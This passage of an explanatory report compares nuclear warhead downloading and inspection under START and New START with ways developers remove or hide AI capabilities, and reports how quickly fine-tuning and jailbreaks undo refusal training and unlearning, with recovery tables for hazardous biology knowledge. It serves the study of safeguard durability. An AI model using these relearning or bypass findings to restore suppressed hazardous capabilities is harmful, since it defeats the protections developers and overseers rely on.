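The inspection revealed even less about how many warheads a missile could carry. The rules let the host cover the mounting platform as well as the reentry vehicles. A Minuteman III downloaded to one warhead would pass whether its platform had one mounting or three, and inspectors might not be able to tell which it had. They also weren't there to count spare reentry vehicles. At bases for missiles carried on trains, the treaty specifically excluded the spares' storage buildings from inspection.

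### Covers and unidentified objects

The covers protected design secrets. The treaty allowed soft covers, which hung like cloth, and hard ones, as long as they did not hamper inspectors in checking the number of reentry vehicles. Inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones. But a cover large enough to hide the shape of one reentry vehicle might also hide a second, and the two sides argued about this for more than a decade. (Inspectors who want to check an AI model without seeing its weights face a similar conflict.)

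A front section can also hold objects that are not reentry vehicles, such as decoys. If the host said an object was not a reentry vehicle, it had to demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction. Showing with a radiation detector that the object gave off no radiation was not enough by itself. The US commentary on the inspection annexes at the Federation of American Scientists explains that the treaty's definition of a reentry vehicle did not require a nuclear weapon inside. If the inspectors saw too many objects and were not convinced by the host, they recorded an "ambiguity" for their governments to take up.

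The treaty did not specify how the host should prove its case. In December 1995, seven months after inspections became possible, American officials welcomed Russia's confirmation that it had to prove its case. They added, in the U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), that a host could do this without a specific treaty procedure. Russia may have been using the lack of a procedure to avoid giving a demonstration, though the statement does not describe the incident that prompted it.

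Russia had complaints too, and by June 1997 its inspectors were questioning how the United States presented the Minuteman III. According to the U.S. State Department, the United States insisted that it was following the treaty but made several concessions, which it listed at a meeting of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. Escorts let inspectors see the lower part of the front section through openings in the service vehicle, and lifted parts of a safety screen around its base. At one team's request, they loosened the cords on the soft covers so that the cloth settled over the reentry vehicles. The inspectors could then see the rough size and shape of the reentry vehicles and tell that the covers were not hanging over empty space.

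Russian officials also objected to the way an American crew had prepared a Peacekeeper for an inspection at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming on April 14, 1997. The United States gave them a photograph of the arrangement and promised to present the missile that way in the future. In the U.S. Defense Department's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), the United States pledged not to equip a third missile, the Trident II, with more than eight reentry vehicles while START lasted. START already attributed eight warheads to the missile, so the pledge repeated an existing duty.

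The most elaborate settlement concerned the SS-25, a Russian truck-carried missile that START counted as carrying one warhead. In February 2006 Russia showed American inspectors how it covered the missile's front section. Together they measured the cover's rigid parts and found that the cover was 229 centimeters long and the narrowest opening in its rear frame was 87 centimeters across. The U.S. Defense Department's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) sets out how later inspections would use these measurements.

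Before each inspection, the Russian crew would thread a wire cable through every part of the rear frame so that nobody could take the frame apart, and the inspectors would seal the cable's ends. They would measure the cover twice and average the results, which had to be within five percent of the 2006 figures. The crew would also tie a cord to the rear frame, leaving the ends visible outside the cover. With two seals on the cord, the inspectors could tell during their 15 minutes that they were looking at the same frame. Afterward they would check the cable, the cord and all three seals.

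If everything matched, the inspectors would write that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of reentry vehicles. They had directly confirmed only that the cover was like the one from the demonstration and that the crew had fitted it the same way. They inferred the number from this, presumably because a rigid cover of this size had no room for a second reentry vehicle. The two sides agreed to this arrangement in May 2007, twelve years after inspections began and less than three years before START expired.

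### What the compliance reports found

According to The Washington Times (2010), the US government's 2005 compliance report listed many unresolved issues with Russia's START compliance, including that the US could not determine whether Russia had exceeded the treaty's warhead limits. The SS-25's covers were probably part of that problem, since the demonstration took place the following year.

The next edition came out in July 2010, after START had expired. According to the Arms Control Association (2010), it found that Russia had complied with the treaty's central limits for all 15 years, although some long-standing issues remained unresolved. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told senators that the two sides had settled most disputes and that most had come from different readings of complicated inspection rules. A critic quoted in the Arms Control Association's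 *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* still called Russia's record "a matter of significant concern".

According to The Moscow Times (2010), Gottemoeller described the remaining disputes as minor and technical, but both governments had agreed to keep them confidential, so outsiders can't fully judge who was right. The two editions don't necessarily conflict, because the central limits used attributed numbers. Russia could formally meet those limits while inspectors remained unsure what was under a particular cover.

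### Which missiles lost warheads

The Soviet Union had finished downloading the SS-N-18 by August 1990. In June 1997, U.S. officials still described the Minuteman III as having three attributed warheads, but by the treaty's deadline of December 2001 the United States had downloaded the 150 Minuteman IIIs at F.E. Warren to one warhead each. This used 300 of the 1,250 warheads it was allowed to download. Because START applied one warhead number to each base, the United States could leave the missiles at its other bases at three.

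START II, which Bush and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, signed in January 1993, would have required much more downloading. It would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, and downloading was the cheapest way to make existing missiles comply. The Minuteman III would have had to lose two warheads. Russia's SS-19 counted as carrying six warheads, so it would have had to lose five, but START allowed a reduction of at most four. START II therefore made an exception for 105 SS-19s, which would have had a total of 525 empty warhead places (105 × 5).

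At American insistence, START II also dropped the requirement to destroy the old platforms. This fits James Timbie's 1991 objection to new platforms. The change would have saved the United States the expense of refitting its Minuteman IIIs, but Russia could have kept six-warhead platforms on missiles counted as carrying one warhead. Putting the warheads back would still have been illegal, but a country would no longer have had to replace the platform first.

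START II never entered into force, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002. The exception for the SS-19 therefore never had any effect.

### Counting the warheads actually mounted

New START, which the two countries signed in April 2010, dropped attributed numbers for missiles and instead counted the reentry vehicles actually on each one. The warheads counted for each side's deployed missiles and bombers could not exceed 1,550.

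Under the new inspection procedure, the host told the visiting team how many reentry vehicles each missile at the base carried, and the team picked one missile and counted its reentry vehicles. A missile declared to carry two would now fail inspection if it carried three, even if it had room for eight. The Union of Concerned Scientists called these counts the first verification of actual warhead numbers. Each missile also had its own identifying code. The treaty's inspection annex, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, allowed inspectors to read the code on the missile they had chosen, which made it harder for the host to substitute another.

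The new method gave a more accurate count, but it removed START's barriers to uploading. The United States could now legally put a second warhead on a Minuteman III downloaded to one, if it reported the change and stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads. It did not have to replace platforms or keep the same load on every missile at a base.

| | START | START II (never in force) | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
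| Warheads counted on a missile | Attributed number | Attributed number | Reentry vehicles actually mounted |
| Most a side could remove from one missile | Four | Four, or five on 105 SS-19s | No limit |
| New platform after downloading | Required for the Minuteman III and for other missiles that lost more than two | Not required | Not required |
| Putting warheads back | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed within the total of 1,550 |

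The Congressional Research Service observed that after the Cold War each country might have more confidence that the other intended to comply. That would help explain why both accepted a treaty that left so much room for more warheads on their missiles. Each could also keep a reserve. The United States used the new rules to finish the reductions it had begun at F.E. Warren, and by June 2014 every deployed Minuteman III carried a single warhead.

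### After the inspections stopped

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that Russia was no longer supplying the data and notifications the treaty required, so the United States could not give details of Russia's total forces. By the time the treaty expired in February 2026, no inspector had counted the warheads on a Russian or American missile for nearly six years.

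Two days after the expiry, arms control specialists Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein discussed it in a podcast episode, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). According to the episode's summary, the two governments had reportedly made a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. This informal promise gave neither side a right to inspect, and if it lasted the full six months, it ended in August.

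The United States still seemed to be observing the old limits in June, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group critical of Russia's treaty record. If so, a large American upload in the first months is unlikely. A small one is still possible, because a country can add warheads to some missiles and stay below 1,550 if it started under the limit or removes warheads elsewhere.

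In November the United States launched an unarmed Minuteman III from California shortly before President Trump met the Russian and Chinese leaders. The Air Force said it had scheduled the test years earlier (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*). The United States runs several such tests a year to check that its aging missiles work, so the launch is not evidence of uploading. At the summit in Shenzhen, China, the three leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This general agreement does not limit how many warheads a missile may carry.

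### How fast, and how many?

Pifer estimated that the United States could have perhaps more than 3,000 warheads deployed within months, which gives a rough idea of the possible scale. The estimate is 16 years old and covers only one of the two countries.

In July 2009, START's count for the United States exceeded the number of warheads actually deployed by about 3,700. Not all of this gap was empty space on working missiles, because START still counted some launchers that no longer held nuclear missiles and counted bombers under separate rules.

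Counting the mountings on the missiles gives a better upper limit on how many warheads could be added. The United States has about 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each. If every platform had three mountings, the missiles could take about 800 more warheads. The real number may be lower, because START required new platforms for the missiles whose warhead loads were reduced at F.E. Warren, and these may have fewer mountings. The United States would also need enough stored warheads of the right kind.

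The work would take time because the silos are far apart. If crews at each of three bases could refit one missile every working day, they would need about 134 working days, or just over six months, to finish all 400. That rate is an assumption, and at half the rate the job would take more than a year.

Crews could add warheads back to missiles on submarines faster than to missiles in silos. An American missile submarine carries up to 20 Trident IIs, each with room for eight warheads. If all 20 carried four each, filling them would add 80 warheads at a single port. Crews would have to visit 40 Minuteman silos to add as many. But crews could load only the submarines that were in port, so a navy would need months to reload its whole fleet without disrupting patrols.

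Uploading warheads takes several months, which once gave the other side a reasonable chance to notice and respond. The end of inspections and data exchanges did not make uploading faster, but the other side would probably now take longer to notice it. Satellite images may show service vehicles at an unusual number of silos, but they can't show what the crews leave inside the silos.

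## How can a developer remove or disable a capability, and what does each method leave behind?

Several methods stop an AI model from showing a skill but leave whatever produces it in the weights, much as a missile could keep its empty mountings after warheads were removed. The table lists eight methods, starting with those that leave the most behind.

| Method | What the developer changes | What the model still has |
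|---|---|---|
| Restricting access or tools | Who can use the model, or what it can operate | The whole capability |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | A separate program around the model | The whole capability |
| Training the model to refuse | When the model declines to answer | The capability, behind a habit of refusing |
| Lowering the likelihood of certain outputs | How probable the unwanted answers are | Much of the underlying knowledge |
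| Disrupting internal representations | How the model processes the unwanted subject | Knowledge that it can't use normally |
| Training a fresh model on a suppressed model's outputs | All or most of the weights | Whatever the suppressed model still showed |
| Confining knowledge to separable weights | How training stores the subject, before deleting that part | Knowledge that leaked into the other weights |
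| Retraining without the relevant data | The training data | Whatever the permitted data teaches |

The order is approximate, especially among the last three. A developer with a retained copy (a version stored before the removal) still has the capability, whichever method it uses.

### One model under two names

The quickest way to disable a capability is to limit who can use the model or which tools it can use. A model that carries out long tasks on a computer needs tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Without a network connection, the model might still write an attack but could not launch it. The weights stay the same, and the developer can lift the restriction by changing a setting.

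A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model called a classifier, that reads each request, each answer or both. If it flags something dangerous, the system can block the answer or pass the request to a weaker model.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes Fable and Mythos as "the same underlying model" in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

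Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so it still has the same skills behind its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 89.6 percent on a test of rediscovering software flaws and 85.1 percent on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target.

Anthropic doesn't claim to have removed anything from Fable. At most, it could truthfully declare that Fable's users can't get the model to do certain tasks, since Anthropic already provides the same skills to Mythos customers.

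Safeguards also interfere with harmless work. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, Fable passed high-risk requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the trade publication ITPro reported. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

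Some users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less capable. The software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* how an outside tester traced the change to the filter, which was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The weights had not changed. A counterpart that only sent requests to a model could also mistake a filter for a weaker model, as these users did.

In the scores Anthropic published for version 5.1, Fable was 5.1 points behind Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. paddo noted that the tasks responsible for the gap had nothing to do with cybersecurity. For version 5.2, Anthropic reported a gap of 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench-Science (74.6 against 75.3 percent). Terminal-Bench-Science is a different test, so the smaller gap doesn't establish that the safeguards became more precise.

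### Changing a finished model

A developer can also fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, by training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals or by rewarding it for choosing a refusal over a helpful answer. This changes the weights, but mostly affects when the model declines. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that people can easily get around such training by wording a request cleverly (a "jailbreak") or fine-tuning the model again.

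Anthropic has also tried to weaken a skill instead of only blocking it. ITPro quoted the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, which means trying to reduce them more than the model's other capabilities.

Some published methods with a similar aim make unwanted answers less likely. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the correct word a probability of 50 percent, and 4.6 if it gives it 1 percent. A method called gradient ascent raises the loss on examples of the unwanted subject, which makes the model less likely to produce those answers.

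Used alone, gradient ascent damages other skills too. Gradient difference, one of the methods that Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested, adds ordinary training on material the model should keep. It minimizes:

−(loss on unwanted examples) + (loss on examples to keep).

One method trains the model to increase its loss on unwanted examples. That loss can rise without limit, so the training may keep distorting the model after its answers have become useless. Another method, maximizing entropy, has a natural stopping point because it trains the model to give every possible next word equal probability.

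These methods may leave much of the knowledge in place. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) concluded from a survey of the research that gradient ascent adds a new round of training rather than reversing the original training, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

Representation misdirection alters a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network produces as it processes text. It pushes these numbers in a random direction when the text concerns the unwanted subject and otherwise keeps them close to their old values. Later layers use the numbers to work out an answer, so they get scrambled input on that subject, although what they learned about it may survive.

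Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while preserving addition and subtraction. After they maximized entropy, the model got 80 percent of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3 percent of multiplication and division problems. Representation misdirection did worse on both, with scores of 62 percent and 6.8 percent.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to reduce the damage by changing less of the model. Their method, LOCUS, works in three steps:

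1. They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swap internal numbers between the two, one part of the network at a time. This reveals which parts the hazardous answer depends on.
2. In those parts, they find the patterns that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones. They set aside whatever overlaps with useful skills and weaken the rest.
3. They train the model further to suppress what remains, while avoiding changes that would harm useful skills.

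The comparison of LOCUS with other methods used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. The hazardous questions came from a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that researchers use as a proxy measure of knowledge about weapons.

| Method | Score on hazardous questions | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8% | 87.4% |
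| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Representation-based | 42.9% | 94.0% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. Every method left the model well above that. Changing more of the model removed little more of the capability. When Das and Roy used LOCUS to edit 5 percent of the weights instead of 1 percent, the hazardous score fell by another 2.4 points, but the share of general ability that the model kept fell from 96.1 to 91.8 percent.

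The figures for general ability are averages over several broad tests, so they could miss a larger loss in a closely related subject, such as the virology a vaccine researcher needs.

### What "unlearning" means

Many researchers call these methods machine unlearning, but strictly the term means making a model forget a specified part of its training data. Let *D* be all the training data, *F* the part to forget, and *R* the rest. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so training twice on *R* gives two slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions, which describe the models a procedure could produce and how likely each one is.

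Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give an exact and an approximate version. Unlearning is exact if the changed model has the same distribution as a model trained from scratch on *R*. It is approximate if:

distance(distribution of the changed model, distribution of a model retrained on *R*) ≤ τ.

Here τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. A common measure of closeness, taken from privacy research, requires that the probability of any set of outcomes under each procedure be at most *e*^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is zero. If 20 percent of retrained models would show some behavior, between 18.1 and 22.1 percent of the changed models must show it.

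The distance can refer to the models' weights or to their behavior, and the choice matters. Lee and colleagues took a model that had learned some unwanted material and trained it to imitate another model that had never learned it. Their answers became almost indistinguishable, but the first model relearned the material much faster than the second learned it. The first model had therefore met a behavioral standard even though its weights still held something that the second model's weights did not.

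A rule about dangerous capabilities would start with a list of tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a skill can't be traced to an exact set of documents. A model could learn it from programming manuals, security advisories and ordinary code, most of which a developer would want to keep. Lee and colleagues therefore treat removing a capability as a separate problem, in which examples of the unwanted skill need not come from the training data.

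A model can still learn some of a capability from small amounts of text in permitted documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents that contained an occasional French phrase. It could still produce some basic French.

A developer could therefore satisfy the strict definition by deleting every hacking manual from its data and retraining the model, and the new model might still be able to hack. Strict unlearning can also remove too much. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model on another company's worked math solutions without permission. If the solutions made the model better at math in general, strict unlearning would have to remove that improvement, even though nobody considers skill at math dangerous.

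Someone also has to decide where a forbidden capability ends, because this can't be determined from the training data. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help people make bombs should only refuse to give step-by-step instructions, or also lose its knowledge of the chemistry behind them.

They conclude that researchers overuse the word "unlearning". They would reserve it for methods judged against a model retrained without specified data, and call the others suppression, editing or refusal, depending on what they do. Part of their concern is that many tests count a model as having forgotten something if it fails to give the expected answer, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A retrained model might score worse, because it could still work out part of the answer from other sources.

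Sree Shankar and colleagues similarly distinguish between suppressing behavior, weakening the internal representations and true forgetting, which they define as making the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. None of the methods they reviewed achieved true forgetting.

There is still a good case for practical suppression, because many people use AI models over the internet and never have access to the weights. For them, a filter that withstands clever requests can prevent harm as well as a change to the weights can. A developer can also add a filter much faster than it can train a new model, and can still let a hospital or a security team use the skill. Yoon and colleagues agree that stopping disclosure is often enough. Sree Shankar and colleagues think suppression is enough to prevent ordinary users from extracting copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge calls for true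 forgetting.

Filtering is less reassuring if the counterpart is worried about the developer itself. A filter keeps customers from using a capability, but the company that runs it can switch it off. Calling a filtered model "unlearned" in a declaration would hide its owner's ability to restore the capability at once.

### Training a fresh model on a suppressed one

Distillation means training one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make models that are cheaper to run, but Lee and colleagues used it to make removal last longer. They first suppressed a capability in the teacher, then trained a student with random starting weights to match the teacher's predictions. Those predictions no longer showed the capability, so most of what remained hidden in the teacher's weights did not carry over to the student.

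Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper method that starts with a damaged copy of the teacher:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random noise.

The number α sets the amount of damage, and β sets the strength of the noise. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher if α is zero, and from scratch if both are 1. At values in between, it keeps a weakened version of the old weights and needs less training to recover its useful skills than a student that starts from scratch, but the removed capability is also easier to restore.

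In tests on small models, the strongest setting made a capability about as hard to restore as retraining without the data did, and took 60 to 80 percent as much computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas perfect filtering would require checking all of it.

The loss of useful skills was larger in a more realistic test. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the procedure lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, by an average of 4.88 percent. The students had trained on only 0.015 percent as much text as the original model. Lee and colleagues expect a developer with more computing power and the original data could do better.

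A student also inherits its teacher's weaknesses. In the arithmetic experiment, students of the teacher trained with representation misdirection did worse than students of the better teacher. A developer that uses distillation also ends up with three models, which are the original, the suppressed teacher and the student. Deleting only the original would leave the teacher, whose hidden capability may be easy to restore.

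### Keeping knowledge in its own weights

A developer can make a capability easier to remove by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject during training, so that it can later set those weights to zero.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this on a model with 254 million weights. They trained it on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each block of the network, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 units in another component. The training followed three rules:

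- When the model read an article labeled as biology, only the reserved weights could change.
- For about a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- For all remaining articles, every weight could change as usual.

The last rule allows for imperfect labels, since an article labeled as medicine may contain a lot of biology. Once the reserved weights began to specialize in biology, unlabeled biology text also tended to change those weights more than the others.

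Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 0.5 to 2 percent of the unlabeled text. With simple filtering, the model would have learned from all of the unlabeled text.

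A model with biology removed this way needed only about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance as an ordinary one. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it did worse than a model trained without the biology articles, but better than one trained without articles on any of the four subjects.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every block of the network. Text about viruses, for example, always trains the virology module but only sometimes changes the shared weights. The developer leaves out that module to serve the model without virology.

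A model scored 0.94 if it did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 94 percent of its training. On a collection of children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general material and 0.95 on the restricted topics it was supposed to keep. Models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.96 on both.

Scores on the removed topics did not fall to zero. On one topic, stories about a deadline, models scored 0.61 with GRAM, and models that had never seen such stories scored 0.65. The models had presumably learned most of the same vocabulary and grammar from the other stories. This is a harmless example of a skill that survives because models can also learn it from permitted text.

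Roland and colleagues then used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the restricted subjects. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, including in models with up to 5 billion weights. One training run could produce models with five different sets of capabilities, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models.

This flexibility would be a problem for a removal rule. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) lists as an advantage that such methods can produce one model with a dangerous capability, for trusted users, and one without. A counterpart would want to know what the developer had done with the removed module. In the tests on virology and the other three subjects, each module had 49 million weights. At two bytes per weight, a module would fit in a file of about 100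 megabytes, and a developer could restore it as easily as remove it.

### Leaving the data out

A developer can also train a new model without material on the unwanted subject. People can't read all the training data, so the developer uses a classifier to choose what to leave out. Rathi and Radford compared discarding whole documents with filtering individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Token filtering either replaces an unwanted token with a blank marker or leaves it in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it.

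Researchers tested filtering of training data by using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Filtering out tokens reduced the largest model's performance on medical text to what an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Discarding whole documents was less effective, reducing performance to what an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/30 of the computation.

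The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Models trained with token filtering answered people's health questions correctly about a tenth as often as unfiltered ones. But Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests of biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects.

Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. This is evidence against the concern that filtering makes a model less safe because it may leave the model knowing too little about a subject to recognize questions it should refuse.

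Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest model was tiny by current standards. Medicine may also be an easy case because much of its vocabulary is distinctive. It would be harder for a classifier to separate text that helps people attack computer networks from text that helps people defend them.

A classifier's mistakes can remove unrelated material from the training data. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology, developed by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025, that caught 98 percent of the relevant material. Only 44 percent of what it flagged was relevant, and using it meant discarding more than 8 percent of the training data.

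*DETER* (2026), which also uses medicine as its test case, describes a newer method that filters medical text out of ordinary training and uses it separately to push the model away from predicting such text. Without the filter, ordinary training would teach the medicine that the separate training is meant to suppress. Pushing against whole documents made medicine harder to relearn than pushing against single tokens did, but the effect was less concentrated.

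To measure what filtering has removed, a developer needs an unfiltered model for comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* illustrates this with Evo 2, a biological model trained without certain viral genomes. Researchers don't know how well Evo 2 would have performed if it had been trained on those genomes, so they can't tell how much capability the filtering removed. A developer that wanted to prove its retraining had worked might therefore have to keep, or create, a model with the forbidden capability.

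Even after successful retraining, a user could supply the missing information, for example by pasting a technical manual into a request, and a capable model might be able to follow it. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have this weakness. A model with a web browser could find the manual itself, so the developer may still need to restrict the model's tools.

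## How quickly can a removed capability be restored?

Further training can bring back most suppressed capabilities within minutes or hours, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. A capability that a model never learned is harder to add, but in one small test, adding one took only about 5 percent as much training as the original. By comparison, crews would need about six months to put the removed warheads back on 400 Minuteman III missiles, according to the rough estimate given earlier.

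### What restoration cost includes

Restoring a removed capability to a target level, such as 90 percent of the original test score, takes computation, data, skill and time. Together, these are the AI counterpart of the time needed to put warheads back. Any of the four can be the bottleneck. For example, a company with thousands of idle chips may lack the right data.

Test scores need two reference points, the original score and the score from guessing. A simple way to express recovery is:

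share recovered = (score after further training − score after removal) ÷ (original score − score after removal).

If a model scored 65 percent originally, 40 percent after removal and 60 percent after more training, it has recovered 20 of the 25 lost points, or 80 percent.

It also helps to compare the training needed to restore a capability with the training needed to teach it to a fresh model. If restoring it takes as much training, the removal left nothing useful behind. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports such a comparison for an artificial grammar. A network learned the grammar and then trained on a version that lacked some of its rules. The researchers trained it on the full grammar again and counted the steps until it used the deleted rules 45 percent of the time (the normal rate was 50 percent). They compared this count with the number of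 steps needed by a network that started from random weights.

At first, the old network relearned most of the rules much faster than the new one learned them. The lowest-level rules were an exception. The new network learned them in very few steps, while the old one took longer because it had to undo the suppression first. The longer the old network had trained without the rules, the longer it took to recover them, and eventually it was no faster than the new one. So ordinary training can apparently erase the traces of a suppressed capability if it goes on long enough. How long that would take in a full-sized language model is unknown.

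How hard it is to restore a capability also depends on who is restoring it. According to Sree Shankar and colleagues, most published tests of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send requests to the model. But a declared removal has to hold against the developer, who has the weights, the computers, the staff and perhaps a copy of the original model.

### What researchers had learned by 2024

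Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. They thought it usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides a capability, so a little more fine-tuning can revive it.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger devised a test that separates reviving old knowledge from teaching new facts. They divided a set of facts into two groups that revealed as little as possible about each other, and made a model unlearn both. Then they retrained it on one group and tested it on the other. If the model could answer questions about the second group, that knowledge must still have been in its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading methods showed recovery rates above 88 percent in Deeb and Roger's work.

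Other researchers found that training on harmless, unrelated material could bring knowledge back too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed these and later experiments and concluded that a few hundred training steps, or fewer, could consistently undo the existing safeguards. (In one step, the model processes a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights once.)

### Recovery in 25 steps

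The newest results show the same weakness in the older methods. In November 2026, Das and Roy tried to restore the biology knowledge they had suppressed in Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned the model on 100 examples and measured its score on biology questions during training. The original model scored 64.8 percent, and guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Removal method | After removal | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
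|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| Representation-based | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

After gradient ascent, the model recovered half of its lost points in about 10 steps, 85 percent in 25, and almost all of them in 100. Recovery was slower after LOCUS, Das and Roy's own method. The model took 50 steps to recover half of the lost points, and by step 100 it had recovered 76 percent and its score was still rising. Results were similar for two smaller models with about 4 billion weights each. Das and Roy therefore describe LOCUS as delaying recovery, not preventing it.

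Some of the early gains may have come from better test-taking. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard version of this biology test, more than any of the suppressed models scored. A model that learned such a trick from 100 examples would improve without recovering any biology knowledge. But the trick can't explain scores near 60 percent, and 100 examples are too few to teach a whole subject, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

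Das and Roy don't report how long the recovery runs took, but it was probably minutes. One stage of their removal procedure also had 100 training steps and took 11.5 minutes on a single GPU (the type of chip used to train AI models).

### Can suppression be made to last?

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why suppression is so easy to undo, and a possible remedy. Some patterns in a model's internal representations vary widely from one passage to another, and others hardly vary at all. Most unlearning methods mainly change the patterns that vary widely, and further training quickly changes those back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about:

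1 − *e*^(−*cvn*),

where *v* is how much the pattern varies, *n* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. When *cvn* equals 1, retraining has reversed 63 percent of the change. For a pattern that varies a hundredth as much, the same number of steps reverses only 1 percent.

So Xiao and colleagues directed the removal at the patterns that vary little. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, using Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some facts and testing on others. Representation misdirection lowered the model's biology score from 64.0 to 26.7 percent, and retraining raised it to 49.8 percent. With the best combination of methods, the score fell to 22.8 percent and retraining raised it only to 26.4 percent, close to guessing. The model also kept nearly all its general knowledge, scoring 64.5 percent on a broad exam, compared with 65.1 percent before removal. Cybersecurity knowledge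 came back a little more, with the score rising from 25.9 to 31.6 percent, compared with 57.6 percent originally.

This is the best evidence here that a developer can change a finished model in a way that lasts, but the result depended heavily on the settings. The procedure excludes a chosen number of the widely varying patterns, and when the researchers excluded two instead of four, the biology score after retraining rose from 24.3 to 36.7 percent. A counterpart therefore couldn't tell whether a removal would last just from knowing which method was used. Xiao and colleagues also warn that people may trust unlearning too much, because their experiments focused on retraining and did not cover every way of recovering knowledge.

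How well distillation resists relearning also depends on the capability. Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model's weights before distilling it. When the removed capability was a language, a damage setting of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 made relearning noticeably slower. For arithmetic, they saw a meaningful effect only from about 0.55. Their models were small, so the thresholds could be quite different in a large one.

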